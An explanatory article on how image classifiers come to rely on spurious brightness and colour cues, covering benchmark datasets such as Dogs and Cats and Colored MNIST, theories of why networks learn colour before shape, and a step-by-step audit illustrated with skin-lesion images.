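# Debiasing image classifiers against spurious brightness and colour correlations without bias labels

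## What it means for a classifier to rely on brightness or colour

An image classifier is a program, nowadays almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "cat". It learns from a training set of pictures labelled with the right class, but this training doesn't specify which properties of a picture the network should use. If most of the dogs in the training set happen to be pale and most of the cats dark, the brightness of the fur predicts the class nearly as well as the animal's shape. A network that sorts by brightness will then do well on similar pictures but is likely to classify a black Labrador as a cat. Debiasing means stopping a classifier from relying on a property of this kind.

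The problem also occurs in medical imaging. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe classifiers that appeared to detect cancer in tissue samples but had actually learned staining patterns specific to one scanner or laboratory. They also complain that researchers have split into communities that study the same failure under different names (shortcut learning, simplicity bias, the Clever Hans effect) and mostly cite their own work. Because the terms vary, it helps to define them with one small example.

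### Ten thousand dogs and cats

Take a training set of 10,000 photographs, half of them dogs and half cats, in which every animal is either bright or dark:

| Images | Number in training | Result of the rule "bright means dog, dark means cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Bright dogs | 4,750 | right |
| Dark dogs | 250 | wrong |
| Bright cats | 250 | wrong |
| Dark cats | 4,750 | right |

The accuracy of a classifier that ignores the animal and applies the brightness rule depends on the mix of images. It gets 9,500 of these 10,000 images right, or 95%. On a test set with 1,000 images from each row, it gets 2,000 of 4,000 right, or 50%, the same as random guessing. On a test set of only dark dogs and bright cats, it gets 0%.

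Any classifier's score on such data breaks down in the same way. Suppose it gets a share A of the bright dogs and dark cats right and a share C of the dark dogs and bright cats, and suppose the bright dogs and dark cats make up a fraction p of the images. Then

```
accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × C
```

In the training mix p is 0.95, so C has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a second classifier uses only shape and is right 90% of the time on every kind of animal. It scores 90% on the training mix, five points below the brightness rule, and 90% on the balanced test set, forty points above it. Anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on images from the same source as the training data would wrongly choose the brightness rule. A network can also rely partly on brightness and partly on shape. If A is 99% and C is 60%, it scores about 97% on the training mix and 79.5% on the balanced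 set.

### Cues, groups and accuracy measures

In this example, the brightness of the fur is the *spurious attribute*, or *cue*, which is a property of the image that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. The shape of the animal is a *core feature*, a property that defines the class. *DDB* (2025) makes the distinction causal, with core features determining the correct label and spurious ones correlating with it because of peculiarities of the data set. Colour can also be a core feature. In the paper's example, the task is to sort photographs of celebrities into blond and non-blond, so hair colour is the core feature, and gender and hair length are the cues.

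A *group* consists of all images that share both a class and a value of the cue, so each row of the table above is one group. A *bias label* records the cue's value for one image, so an image's class and bias label together determine its group. Brightness is continuous, and splitting it into two values is a convenience. Delzer and Bender also split the continuous cues in their experiments into two values. They study one cue at a time but acknowledge that several can act at once.

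Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, call an image *bias-aligned* if a decision rule based on the cue classifies it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* if that rule gets it wrong. In the example, bright dogs and dark cats are bias-aligned, while dark dogs and bright cats are bias-conflicting. Which term applies depends on the training set as well as the image. If most dogs in the training set had been dark, a dark dog would be bias-aligned.

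*Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the classifier with the smallest average loss over the training images, the loss being a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) has it in the usual form, where h is a classifier, ℓ the loss, and xᵢ and yᵢ the i-th of n images and its class:

```
h* = argmin over h of  (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)
```

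Every image has the same weight, 1/n, in the training loss. In the example, the conflicting images supply 500 of the 10,000 terms, so misclassifying all of them adds little to the loss. A network can even reduce the loss to zero by memorising those 500 images and classifying the rest by brightness. Networks also tend to learn brightness and colour before shape.

Average accuracy on held-out data does not expose this, because, as Delzer and Bender point out, validation and test images often contain the same correlation as the training images. Researchers therefore use other measures. *Unbiased accuracy* is accuracy on an *unbiased test set*, which has equally many images in every group, so that the cue does not predict the class. Nobody has to assemble such a set physically. For a collection of celebrity faces with very uneven groups, Nam and colleagues computed the accuracy within each group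 and averaged the results. *Bias-conflicting accuracy* counts only the conflicting images. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, or in the notation of *NeuronTune* (2025), with f the classifier and D(g) the test images of group g:

```
WGA = min over g of  Acc(f, D(g))
```

Worst-group accuracy can be well below bias-conflicting accuracy. If a test set has equally many dark dogs and bright cats, a classifier that recognises 80% of the dogs and 40% of the cats has a bias-conflicting accuracy of 60% and a worst-group accuracy of 40%. Neither number falls when debiasing reduces accuracy on images that the original classifier already got right, unless the reduction is so large that one of those groups becomes the worst. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore reports accuracy on aligned images alongside worst-group accuracy.

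### The condition in symbols

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, describe the problem with mutual information, a quantity that measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. With b(X) for the cue of an image X, and Y for its class, their condition is

```
I(b(X_train); Y)  ≫  I(b(X_test); Y)  ≈  0
```

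The cue carries a lot of information about the class in the training data and almost none in the test data. In the running example, dogs and cats are equally common, so there is one bit of uncertainty about an image's class before looking at it. Knowing the brightness of a training image cuts this to about 0.29 bits, so the mutual information between brightness and class is about 0.71 bits. On the balanced test set, the mutual information is exactly zero.

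On a test set of only dark dogs and bright cats, however, the mutual information is one bit, because brightness still determines the class, with the link reversed. So the condition holds when the link has disappeared from the test data but not when it has reversed. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses a wider definition that allows the correlation to be weaker or inverted at test time. The term *shifted test distribution* covers any link between cue and class that is weaker than in training, absent or reversed.

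Kim and colleagues add a second condition, which concerns the classifier and not the data. A network relies heavily on the cue when

```
I(b(X); g(f(X)))  ≫  0
```

where f is the part of the network that extracts features and g the part that turns them into a prediction. This is close to a formal definition of reliance, but it matters a great deal which images go into it. The predictions of a perfect classifier are identical to the true classes, so on the training mix they also share 0.71 bits with brightness, even if the classifier makes no use of brightness whatever. A high value is evidence of reliance only on images where cue and class are independent.

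### How Kim and colleagues built Dogs and Cats

The running example is a milder version of a data set that Kim and colleagues made from a public competition on the website Kaggle, with 25,000 labelled training photographs and 12,500 test photographs. They sorted the animals by hand into bright, dark and other. Dalmatians and white cats with dark brown stripes, for instance, counted as "other" and stayed out of the training data. The remaining images form two training sets:

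- TB1 ("train-biased 1") holds 10,047 images of bright dogs and dark cats.
- TB2 holds 6,738 images of dark dogs and bright cats.

The total is 16,785 images, so about a third of the labelled photographs were dropped as ambiguous. The benchmark therefore contains fewer ambiguous images than a random sample of pet photographs would.

Kim and colleagues trained networks on one of the sets and tested them on the other, where every image is bias-conflicting. They also tested on the 12,500 competition images. Their true classes are not public, so the researchers trained an "oracle" network on all 25,000 labelled photographs and measured accuracy as agreement with its answers. The competition set may also be only roughly unbiased. In the labelled photographs, bright dogs and dark cats outnumber dark dogs and bright cats by about 60 to 40. If the test photographs are similar, the brightness rule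 would classify around 60% of the clear cases correctly.

TB1 and TB2 are harsher than the running example because neither contains a single bias-conflicting image, so class labels alone don't show whether the task is to tell dogs from cats or bright from dark. *Invariance Pair Guidance* calls this a perfect spurious correlation, and *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) describes the task as almost unsolvable with one label per image. Kim and colleagues also used colour labels, which they computed from the pixels by downsampling each image by a factor of four and sorting the colour values into eight levels, and they trained the network to discard that information. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) uses eleven training sets, in which the share of dark dogs and light cats rises from 0% to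 100% in steps of ten points. Brightness predicts the class perfectly at 0% and 100%, and the bias disappears at 50%.

Other researchers have made their own versions. *Network Randomization* (2019) keeps the total separation and divides the images of the reverse kind into a validation set and a test set. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a new split of the labelled photographs, because the competition's test labels are not public, and mixes in a few conflicting images.

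| Version | Aligned training images | Conflicting training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, TB1 | 10,047 | 0 | 6,738 conflicting; separately, 12,500 with oracle labels |
| *Network Randomization* | 10,047 | 0 | 5,738 conflicting (another 1,000 for validation) |
| Lee and colleagues | 8,037 | 80 or 452 | conflicting only |
| *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* | 3,425 | 685 | 2,400, balanced |

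The last column can be misleading because a reported "unbiased accuracy" on Dogs and Cats may be bias-conflicting accuracy. Lee, Park and colleagues left all aligned images out of their test set but still called it unbiased, and *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) uses the word in the same way for the same data. The brightness rule scores 0% on such a set, whereas it would score 50% on a balanced one.

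### Two data sets called Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Colouring the digits so that colour correlates with class gives researchers a test bed that is easy to control, and they have controlled it in two ways.

Kim and colleagues assigned a mean colour to each of the ten digits. For every training image, they drew a colour from a normal distribution around the mean colour of its class, with a variance σ² between 0.02 and 0.05. For every test image, they first picked one of the ten mean colours at random. A small variance makes the bias strong because the colours of a class stay close together. A larger variance makes colour less informative because similar colours, such as the teal of 1 and the blue of 3, overlap. Even then, every training zero gets a colour drawn around red, and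 none is deliberately given the colour of another digit.

Nam and colleagues give each digit the colour of its own class with a fixed probability, and otherwise one of the other nine colours, chosen uniformly. The strength of the bias is the share of aligned images, those with their own class's colour, which they set to 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5%. At 99.5%, the training set has about 300 conflicting images, those with another class's colour. These are split among ninety combinations of digit and colour, so each combination has three or four images. Nam and colleagues set the spread of the colours separately and treat it as the difficulty of the cue.

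Scores from the two versions cannot be compared. Nam and colleagues' version contains 300 or more bias-conflicting images for a method to find, while Kim and colleagues' version contains none, apart from accidental overlaps of colour. The parameters are also easy to confuse because both ranges go up to 0.05, which is a variance for Kim and colleagues but a standard deviation for Nam and colleagues, equivalent to a variance of 0.0025. If both measure colour on the same scale, that is an eighth of the smallest variance Kim and colleagues used. One study also used a network with four convolutional layers, while the other used one with three fully connected hidden layers.

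Having ten classes also changes what the accuracy measures mean. A rule based on colour alone would score 10% on an unbiased Colored MNIST test set, whereas the brightness rule scores 50% on balanced dogs and cats. Nine tenths of such a Colored MNIST test set is bias-conflicting, so unbiased accuracy is close to bias-conflicting accuracy. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a copy whose test set has 1,037 aligned and 8,963 conflicting images.

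### How much a method has to know about the cue

Debiasing methods differ in what they require before training starts. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing*, Lee and colleagues mark each method by whether it needs bias labels and whether it needs to know the type of bias in advance. Nam and colleagues sort methods in much the same way, and three levels of knowledge come out of it:

1. Bias labels for every training image. In the running example, someone has recorded for each of the 10,000 photographs whether the animal is bright or dark.
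2. Knowledge of the type of cue only. The developer suspects colour or brightness, has no record for individual images, and builds the method around that suspicion. ReBias, for instance, uses an auxiliary network that can take in only small patches of an image, and so captures colour and texture better than shape.
3. No knowledge of the cue. The developer has the images and their classes and nothing else.

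Debiasing "without bias labels" covers cases where the developer knows only the type of cue and cases where they know nothing about it.

When the bias is brightness or colour, there is little difference between having bias labels and knowing the type of bias, because a program can compute both properties from the pixels, as Kim and colleagues did. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing* still counts their method among those that need bias labels, although the colour labels required no human work. Computed labels are not quite the same as recorded ones, though. The average brightness of a photograph includes the background, so a picture of a black cat in the snow is bright, and Kim and colleagues did sort the animals by hand when they built TB1 and TB2.

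Methods that have no knowledge of the cue still make assumptions. Nam and colleagues, whose method uses only images and class labels, assume that the cue is easier to learn than the class and that the training set contains some bias-conflicting images. The 500 bias-conflicting images in the running example would satisfy the second assumption, but TB1 would not. Whatever the training method, computing worst-group accuracy requires a bias label for every test image.

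## Why networks learn colour and brightness before shape

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where location predicted class. The network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted class. Classifying by shape would have fitted the training pictures just as well, so something other than the data must determine which rule the network learns.

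### Four cues that predict the label equally well

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) adapts a card-sorting test that measures how flexibly people switch between sorting rules. Each image shows a triangle, square or ellipse on a black background, in varying colours, scales and orientations. In the training set these four cues always vary together, so a network can use any one of them to classify every image correctly.

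In the test images, the cues vary independently. Suppose that in training small objects always belonged to class 1, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3. A small blue triangle then has no single correct label, but the network's output shows which cue it used: class 1 means scale, class 2 means shape and class 3 means colour. Scimeca and colleagues tested each network on all combinations and scored it once per cue, treating the class that cue indicated as the correct label. With three classes, a network that used only colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues, and no network could score 100% for two cues at once.

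The researchers trained a fully connected feed-forward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches. All three scored near 100% for colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer stayed at 33.3% for everything else, while ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was much the same across ten random starting points per network. When the researchers removed colour from the set of matching cues, scale rather than shape took its place.

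Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on UTKFace, a collection of about 33,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none dominated as colour had. These three cues also did not fully explain the networks' perfect scores on images with matching cues, so the networks probably used another cue that nobody had labelled. Scimeca and colleagues interpret the preference for ethnicity as a preference for skin colour. That is plausible, but ethnicity labels also correlate with other facial features, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those features from that of skin colour.

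### Short descriptions take up more of the parameter space

Their explanation starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Nobody can compute it in general, so they approximated it by the size of the smallest network that could memorise the labels. They varied the width of ResNet20 and recorded how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it needed to get the training error below 1%.

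| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

Shape needs about fifteen times as many parameters as colour, and the order of the four cues is the same as in ResNet20's test results. The second step comes from earlier theoretical work. If someone sets a network's parameters at random, the probability p(f) that it computes a particular function f has an approximate upper limit that falls exponentially with the function's complexity K(f), where a and b are constants:

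```
p(f)  ≲  2^(−a·K(f) + b)
```

Simple functions can therefore take up far more of the parameter space than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at one of them. To test this, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that already relied on one cue, shifted their parameters by increasing amounts and retrained them. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had relied on shape, scale or orientation gradually switched to colour.

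These results show that colour was the easiest cue in these images and that easier cues tended to need fewer parameters. They are weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the comparison has only four data points and shape ranked above scale in the shift experiment, the reverse of their order by parameter count. The counts also depend on which classes the researchers chose. White, red, green and blue are easy to tell apart, and four similar shades of brown would presumably need more parameters. The formula also describes parameters drawn at random, whereas real training adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss.

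### What happens when digit and colour swap roles

Scimeca and colleagues made all the cues perfectly predictive, but in most biased data sets the core feature is more reliable than the cue. Nam and colleagues tested whether this is enough to make a network use the core feature. On their version of Colored MNIST, they trained networks to recognise the digit, with colour as the cue, and then to recognise the colour, with the digit as the cue. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which the type of image corruption correlates with the class of object. The table gives accuracy on an unbiased test set.

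| Target | Cue | Trained on unbiased data | Trained on biased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 96.41% | 50.34% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Object | Corruption | 80.00% | 22.72% |
| Corruption | Object | 99.62% | 98.34% |

The first result matches their figure for training data with 99% aligned images. The same kind of link between digit and colour lowers accuracy by 46 percentage points in one direction and almost not at all in the other. Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on biased data gives lower accuracy on an unbiased test set than training on unbiased data does, and *benign* if it doesn't. They conclude that a bias is malignant when the cue is easier to learn than the target. In this experiment, though, they don't measure ease of learning separately but infer it from the same drop in accuracy that it is supposed to explain. The parameter counts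 of Scimeca and colleagues partly address this problem by giving a separate reason to rank colour as simpler than shape, but they are for different images.

Under a malignant bias, the training loss on aligned images falls quickly to almost zero. The loss on conflicting images rises at first and starts to fall only once the aligned images are nearly fitted. Under a benign bias, the two loss curves are almost indistinguishable. Aligned images are in the majority in both cases, so their number alone can't explain why the network fits them first under a malignant bias.

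The loss on conflicting images rises as the network learns the spurious cue, because it gives their correct class a lower probability. The usual loss for an image is the negative logarithm of that probability. At the start, a network with ten classes gives each about 10%, so the loss is about 2.3. If it then learns to classify red digits as 0, it might give the correct class for a red 7 perhaps 1%, which doubles the loss on that image to 4.6. Later the aligned images contribute almost nothing to the total loss, so any further reduction has to come from the conflicting ones. Learning from Failure, a method by Nam and colleagues, uses the early gap in loss between aligned and conflicting images to find the conflicting ones without bias labels.

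### Availability against predictive value

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that the phrase "easy to learn" tends to conflate. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the class, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated artificial data with a core feature that gave the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more reliable, and made the shortcut more available by scaling it up. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier, because some use of the shortcut can be justified when the two features are correlated.

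When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut feature was scaled up enough, they relied mainly on it even if it was less predictive than the other feature. This bias was stronger in deep networks than in shallow ones, and stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear networks.

In a version with pictures, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours predicted the class, and the size of each shape determined its availability. ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, relied on the larger shape, and at a size ratio of four it did so even when the smaller one was more predictive. This suggests that the brightness of fur is such an effective cue partly because fur covers most of the animal, while the shapes of the ears and muzzle depend on a small part of the picture. Colour also contributes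 to availability in photographs. On Waterbirds, a data set in which the background correlates with the type of bird, removing colour from the background made networks better at classifying birds on atypical backgrounds.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for when availability wins. They used the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation that describes the training of a very wide network as a comparison between inputs with a fixed measure of similarity. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the bias is towards feature 1 when

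```
a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂      with   ρ = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2))
```

Here a is the availability of a feature and ρ its predictivity, which the second formula converts into μ. A core feature with 90% predictivity has a μ of about 1.28, and a shortcut with 85% has about 1.04. The network therefore favours the shortcut once it is only about 1.24 times as available as the core feature. The condition predicts the direction of the bias but not its size, and the proof assumes tightly clustered data and an approximate kernel. For linear networks, the same analysis finds no availability bias.

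Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the same kernel to explain the speed of learning. It splits what the network has to learn into independent patterns, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. Under a squared-error loss, the remaining error on pattern i after training time t, at learning rate η, is

```
errorᵢ(t) = e^(−η·λᵢ·t) × errorᵢ(0)
```

If the pattern for colour has ten times the eigenvalue of the pattern for shape, 63% of the error for shape remains when only 1% of the error for colour is left. Lim and colleagues proved that, in linear networks, patterns belonging to larger clusters of images have larger eigenvalues. The 4,750 bright dogs in the running example therefore influence early training far more than the 250 dark ones.

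They also found that these patterns keep a larger influence on the output after training, even in a linear network, provided that the images within each cluster vary enough. This effect vanishes if the clusters are very tight, as Hermann and colleagues assumed, so linear networks appear harmless partly because of that assumption. On a two-class version of Colored MNIST with 95% aligned images, a small nonlinear network followed colour more closely than digit shape only early in training. It learned shape later and less completely, ending at about 92% accuracy on balanced test images, compared with more than 98% for the original MNIST.

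### Results on brightness itself

Most of these experiments test colour without isolating brightness. The white, red, green and blue shapes used by Scimeca and colleagues, for example, also differ in lightness. Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) separated the two in their benchmark, *DiagViB-6*, which shows digits whose position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture can be varied independently. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise one property while a second was perfectly correlated with it, then tested the network on images where that correlation was broken.

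ResNet18 used position as a shortcut for every other property and texture for none. Eulig and colleagues rank the properties from most robust to most vulnerable, with hue and lightness directly after position and ahead of shape. When hue matched shape in every training image, accuracy at recognising shape was 0%. It rose to 98% when 5% of the training images broke the match. Eulig and colleagues warn that their choice of classes was arbitrary and that the ranking holds only for their data. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, are known for relying on texture, which ResNet18 did not use as a shortcut here.

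Lim and colleagues ran the most direct test on photographs, using Dogs and Cats with the same proportions as the running example. They got the following results on balanced test images, averaged over five runs.

| Group | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Bright dogs | 93.8% |
| Dark dogs | 93.8% |
| Bright cats | 22.6% |
| Dark cats | 90.6% |

Unbiased accuracy is about 75%, but worst-group accuracy is under 23%. In effect, the network predicted "cat" only when the animal looked like a cat and was also dark. If it had used brightness alone, it would have misclassified the dark dogs too. Because it classified them correctly, a developer who checked only dark dogs would have found nothing wrong.

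How much a network relies on brightness also depends on its starting parameters. Lim and colleagues compared a ResNet18 with random starting parameters to one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats. The randomly initialised network relied more on the shortcut, while the pretrained one relied more on the actual class. For the pretrained network, the true label was also easier to learn than the shortcut by their kernel measure. Such pretraining may help less with images unlike those in ImageNet, such as the tissue samples with scanner-specific stains.

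An older result also shows that not every network puts colour before shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) took an Inception network trained on ImageNet and compared its internal features for an object with those for two others, one matching the object in shape and the other in colour. The object's features were closer to those of the shape match in 68% of cases on photographs from psychological experiments, and in 97% on a set of pictures from the web. These percentages varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The result does not contradict Scimeca and colleagues, because colour does not perfectly predict the class in ImageNet.

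### How reliable the cue has to be

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, directly varied the reliability of a cue, using texture rather than colour or brightness. They laid one of ten textures over each photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten object classes, and set the *match probability*, the chance that the texture was the one assigned to the object's class. At 0.10 the texture carries no information about the class, and at 1.00 it determines the class.

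In the main experiment they froze existing image encoders and trained only a simple classifier, or probe, on their output. The scores are averages over six encoders and raw pixels. *Conflict accuracy* corresponds to bias-conflicting accuracy, and *texture choice* is how often the probe predicted the texture's class on images with another class's texture.

| Match probability | Accuracy with the training mix | Conflict accuracy | Texture choice |
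|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.579 | 0.569 | 0.049 |
| 0.50 | 0.840 | 0.508 | 0.183 |
| 0.75 | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.293 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.855 |

As the cue became more reliable, accuracy on the training mix rose to 100% while conflict accuracy fell from 0.569 to 0.114. Conflict accuracy fell 12 points between match probabilities of 0.10 and 0.75, and more than 33 points between 0.75 and 1.00, where the last conflicting images disappear. This fits the jump that Eulig and colleagues saw with only 5% of conflicting images. Making the texture fainter also helped, as expected from the work on availability. At a match probability of 1.00, conflict accuracy was 0.282 with the faintest overlay and 0.078 with the strongest.

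Park and colleagues addressed colour only in a control experiment. In a smaller test with four classes, they made the textures grey to check that the probes were not just detecting a colour typical of each class. Conflict accuracy still fell, from 0.814 at a match probability of 0.25 to 0.026 at 1.00. The study is therefore evidence about how a cue's reliability affects shortcut learning in general, and its exact numbers may not carry over to brightness or colour.

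They also trained whole networks, first with a texture of varying reliability and then on data in which the texture was highly predictive. After the first stage, networks that had seen an uninformative texture had a conflict accuracy of 0.305, compared with 0.088 for those trained at a match probability of 0.75. One pass through the second data set cut the 0.305 to 0.047. After 48 passes it was zero, and the networks followed the texture on every conflicting image.

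## Checking whether a classifier relies on brightness or colour

An audit for a brightness or colour cue needs the trained classifier and a set of held-out images with their correct classes. It usually needs no bias labels recorded by hand, because the second step computes them. The audit has five steps:

1. Decide whether the cue is spurious for the task or partly informative.
2. Compute the cue for every image.
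3. Count the images in each combination of class and cue, and measure the association.
4. Compare the classifier's accuracy across these combinations.
5. Change only the brightness or colour of the images and count how many predictions change.

### Deciding whether the cue is spurious

A simple test of whether a cue is spurious is to imagine changing it alone and ask whether the correct label would change. A dog with darker fur is still a dog. In dermatology, however, redness is a sign of inflammation, so making a rash less red can change the correct diagnosis. Redness that comes from a warm lamp or the camera's colour settings is still spurious.

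In chest X-rays, too, brightness depends on both disease and display settings. Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look brighter, as Kumar, Fathi and colleagues note in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023). Radiologists also change the brightness through windowing, which spreads a chosen range of grey levels over the full range from black to white. In *WindowNet*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) let a network learn its own window settings. Its average AUC was 0.812, compared with 0.759 for a common architecture without windowing. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Discarding all brightness information from X-rays would probably remove some information useful for diagnosis.

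Kim and colleagues trained a network to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities, using women under 30 and men of 40 or over. It got only 59.9% right on older women and younger men. Training it to discard age raised this to 68.0%. The same method gained more on Dogs and Cats, where discarding colour raised accuracy on the reversed set from 75.0% to 90.3%. Kim and colleagues suspect the gain was smaller for faces because age and gender are not fully independent, so discarding one loses some information about the other.

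### Computing the cue from the pixels

The simplest measure of brightness is mean luminance. For each pixel, with red, green and blue values proportional to the amount of light, it is

```
L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B
```

and the program averages L over the image. The weights reflect the eye's greater sensitivity to green. For colour, a histogram counts how many pixels fall into each range of colours.

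Kim and colleagues made their colour labels by reducing each 28 × 28 digit image to a 7 × 7 grid and each colour channel from 256 values to eight levels. Each level covers 32 values, so teal (0, 128, 128) becomes (0, 4, 4) if the levels are numbered from zero. The grid suited their purpose of training a second network to predict the colours, but an audit needs one value per image, such as the most common colour among the digit's pixels.

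Whole-image brightness is less reliable for photographs because it mixes the animal, the background and the exposure. In the earlier example of a black cat in the snow, if the cat has a luminance of 5 on a scale from 0 to 100 and fills 30% of the picture, and the snow has a luminance of 80, the mean is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 80 = 57.5. If a pale dog with a luminance of 60 fills 30% of another picture, and a dark sofa with a luminance of 10 fills the rest, the mean is 25. A program that splits images by their mean would label the cat as bright and the dog as dark.

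Measuring luminance only inside an outline of the animal excludes the background, which can then count as a second cue. Exposure still affects the result, since halving it reduces the pale dog's measured luminance from 60 to 30. The camera settings stored with a photograph can help with this, if they still exist.

Some cues are visible objects that a simple average can't capture. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) labels these cues from a few examples. An expert marks the same number of images for each value of the cue, such as with and without a ruler, and spreads them evenly across the classes. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the program averages the marked images' lists for each cue value. Every other image then gets the cue value whose average is most similar to its own list. Without the even spread, the averages could also reflect the difference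 between the classes.

### Counting class against cue

For two classes and two cue values, a common measure of association is the phi coefficient, where a and b are the counts in the first row of the table and c and d those in the second:

```
φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))
```

The φ coefficient is 0 when the cue and the class are independent and 1 or −1 when either determines the other. The 10,000 dogs and cats in the running example have a φ of 0.90. With more than two classes or cue values, mutual information serves the same purpose.

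A single coefficient can hide a serious problem, as a well-known collection of skin photographs shows. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes images of benign and malignant lesions, and many of the benign ones contain a coloured patch, a chart for calibrating colour. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 21,804 of these images:

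| Class | With patch | Without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,973 | 10,325 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,506 |

These counts give a φ of only 0.30, because more than half of the benign images also have no patch. But every image with a patch is benign, so a classifier can predict "benign" whenever it detects a patch without making a training error. The absence of malignant images with a patch is therefore a stronger warning than φ. It also means that held-out images from this source can't be used to test how the classifier handles such images.

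### Comparing accuracy across the cells

Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on 80% of these images and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified 99.9% of benign lesions with a patch but only 53.7% of those without one. Its overall accuracy on benign lesions, 75.0%, does not show this difference.

About 21 points of the 46-point gap depend on the patch. When Nauta and colleagues digitally removed the patches, accuracy on the benign images that had them fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. The other 25 points probably come from other differences between the images. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), which compares accuracy in the same three groups, suggests that the images with patches are easier even for a classifier that ignores the patch, because they show the lesion at a smaller scale.

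Accuracy should be compared between images of the same class with and without the cue. Nadir and colleagues report a simple classifier that reached 98.2% average accuracy on a later ISIC collection, with rulers as the cue, and 0% in its worst group. These scores don't show that the classifier relied on rulers, because about 98% of the lesions in that collection are benign, and a classifier that always answers "benign" would get the same two scores without using the ruler. Only a difference in accuracy between malignant lesions with and without a ruler, or between benign lesions with and without one, would suggest that the classifier relies on it.

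Small cells also make the measured accuracy uncertain. If an audit set has 50 dark dogs and the classifier labels half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Even the test set of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces, has only 180 blond men, compared with 9,767 non-blond women.

### Changing only the brightness or colour

A difference between cells may not be caused by the cue, because the images in them may also differ in other ways. A more direct test is to change only the cue in a held-out image and check whether the prediction changes. For brightness, a program can scale the luminance of a pale dog to match that of a typical dark dog, then do the reverse with dark animals. For colour, it can shift the hue while keeping the luminance fixed. The main result is the share of images whose predicted class changes.

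If darkening a picture changes the prediction from dog to cat and brightening changes it from cat to dog, the classifier is using the correlation between brightness and class in its training data. If darkening causes errors in both directions, the classifier may just be less accurate on dark pictures. Strong brightening turns the lightest areas pure white and erases the fur's texture, so the change should stay within the range of real photographs. Changing the whole picture tests reliance on overall brightness, while changing only the pixels inside the animal's outline tests reliance on the brightness of its fur.

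Nauta and colleagues ran a version of this test on the ISIC images. They used an inpainting network to replace patches in benign images with plausible skin, and they copied patches into malignant images. They counted a prediction as malignant if the classifier's probability for that class was at least 0.4.

| Change | Share correct before | Share correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | 99.9% | 78.8% |
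| Patch added to malignant images | 88.6% | 19.1% |

Adding a patch made the classifier miss another 69.5% of all the malignant lesions tested. Nauta and colleagues describe this as 69.5% of the lesions it had initially classified correctly, but that share would be about 78% based on their before-and-after scores.

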